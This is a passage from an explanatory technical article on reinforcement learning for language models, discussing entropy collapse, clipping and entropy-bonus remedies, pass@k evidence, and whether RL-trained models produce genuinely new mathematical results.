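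But entropy can also fall because a model has stopped making certain errors. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that total entropy can't distinguish this from the loss of useful strategies. Suppose a model uses two correct methods and one wrong method equally often, which gives 1.58 bits of entropy. If training removes any one of the three, the entropy falls to one bit, but the answers are all correct if it removed the wrong method and half wrong if it removed a correct one.

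Clay and colleagues found similar ambiguity when they rewarded models at random. With a broad range of prompts, an OLMo 3 model's entropy rose sharply and its performance collapsed. With only 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly, but accuracy on GSM8K still dropped from 86 to about 32 per cent.

The simplest remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, as in Soft Actor-Critic. Another is to change GRPO's clipping. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent before clipping sets its gradient to zero, while one at 80 per cent can rise to 96 per cent. A higher limit gives rare tokens more room to rise. *STARE* (2026) reports that raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only delays the collapse. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy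 Curve Control* (2026) argues that performance can improve without a fall in entropy, and schedules the entropy level like a learning rate.

These methods can keep a model from losing alternatives, but there is less evidence that they widen the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing. They also tested DAPO, which uses the higher clipping limit, and its results were close to those of five other algorithms. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same but gave a much lower pass@128, although such a penalty might be expected to protect coverage.

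The six-choice example suggests why more entropy is of limited use for hard problems. Suppose an entropy bonus doubled the chance of the right choice at every step, from 10 to 20 per cent. The full solution would become 64 times as likely, but a set of 64 samples would still include it only 0.4 per cent of the time. Because the bonus doesn't depend on which choices are right, it would also make many wrong ones more common. A reward for intermediate steps helps much more, if someone can provide a reliable one.

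### New mathematical results

Language models trained with reinforcement learning have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they can produce results that were not in their training data. The remaining dispute is about how much pretraining, reinforcement learning, and the search and checking around the model each contribute.

Making known steps more reliable may account for more of the improvement from online reinforcement learning than the word "sharpening" suggests. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, each of a kind the pretrained model gets right 90 per cent of the time. The model would complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step to 99 per cent, the model would succeed 37 per cent of the time. In principle, the pretrained model could have found the same proof with enough samples and a reliable checker,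 but the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical for longer proofs. At 300 steps, the pretrained model would need about 50 trillion attempts on average, compared with about 20 after reinforcement learning.

To settle which description fits the new results, researchers would have to give the pretrained model the same tools and search budget as the trained one, on problems of the same difficulty. Pass@k with a few hundred attempts is not enough. The controlled experiments in this dispute mostly used small models and problems with known answers.
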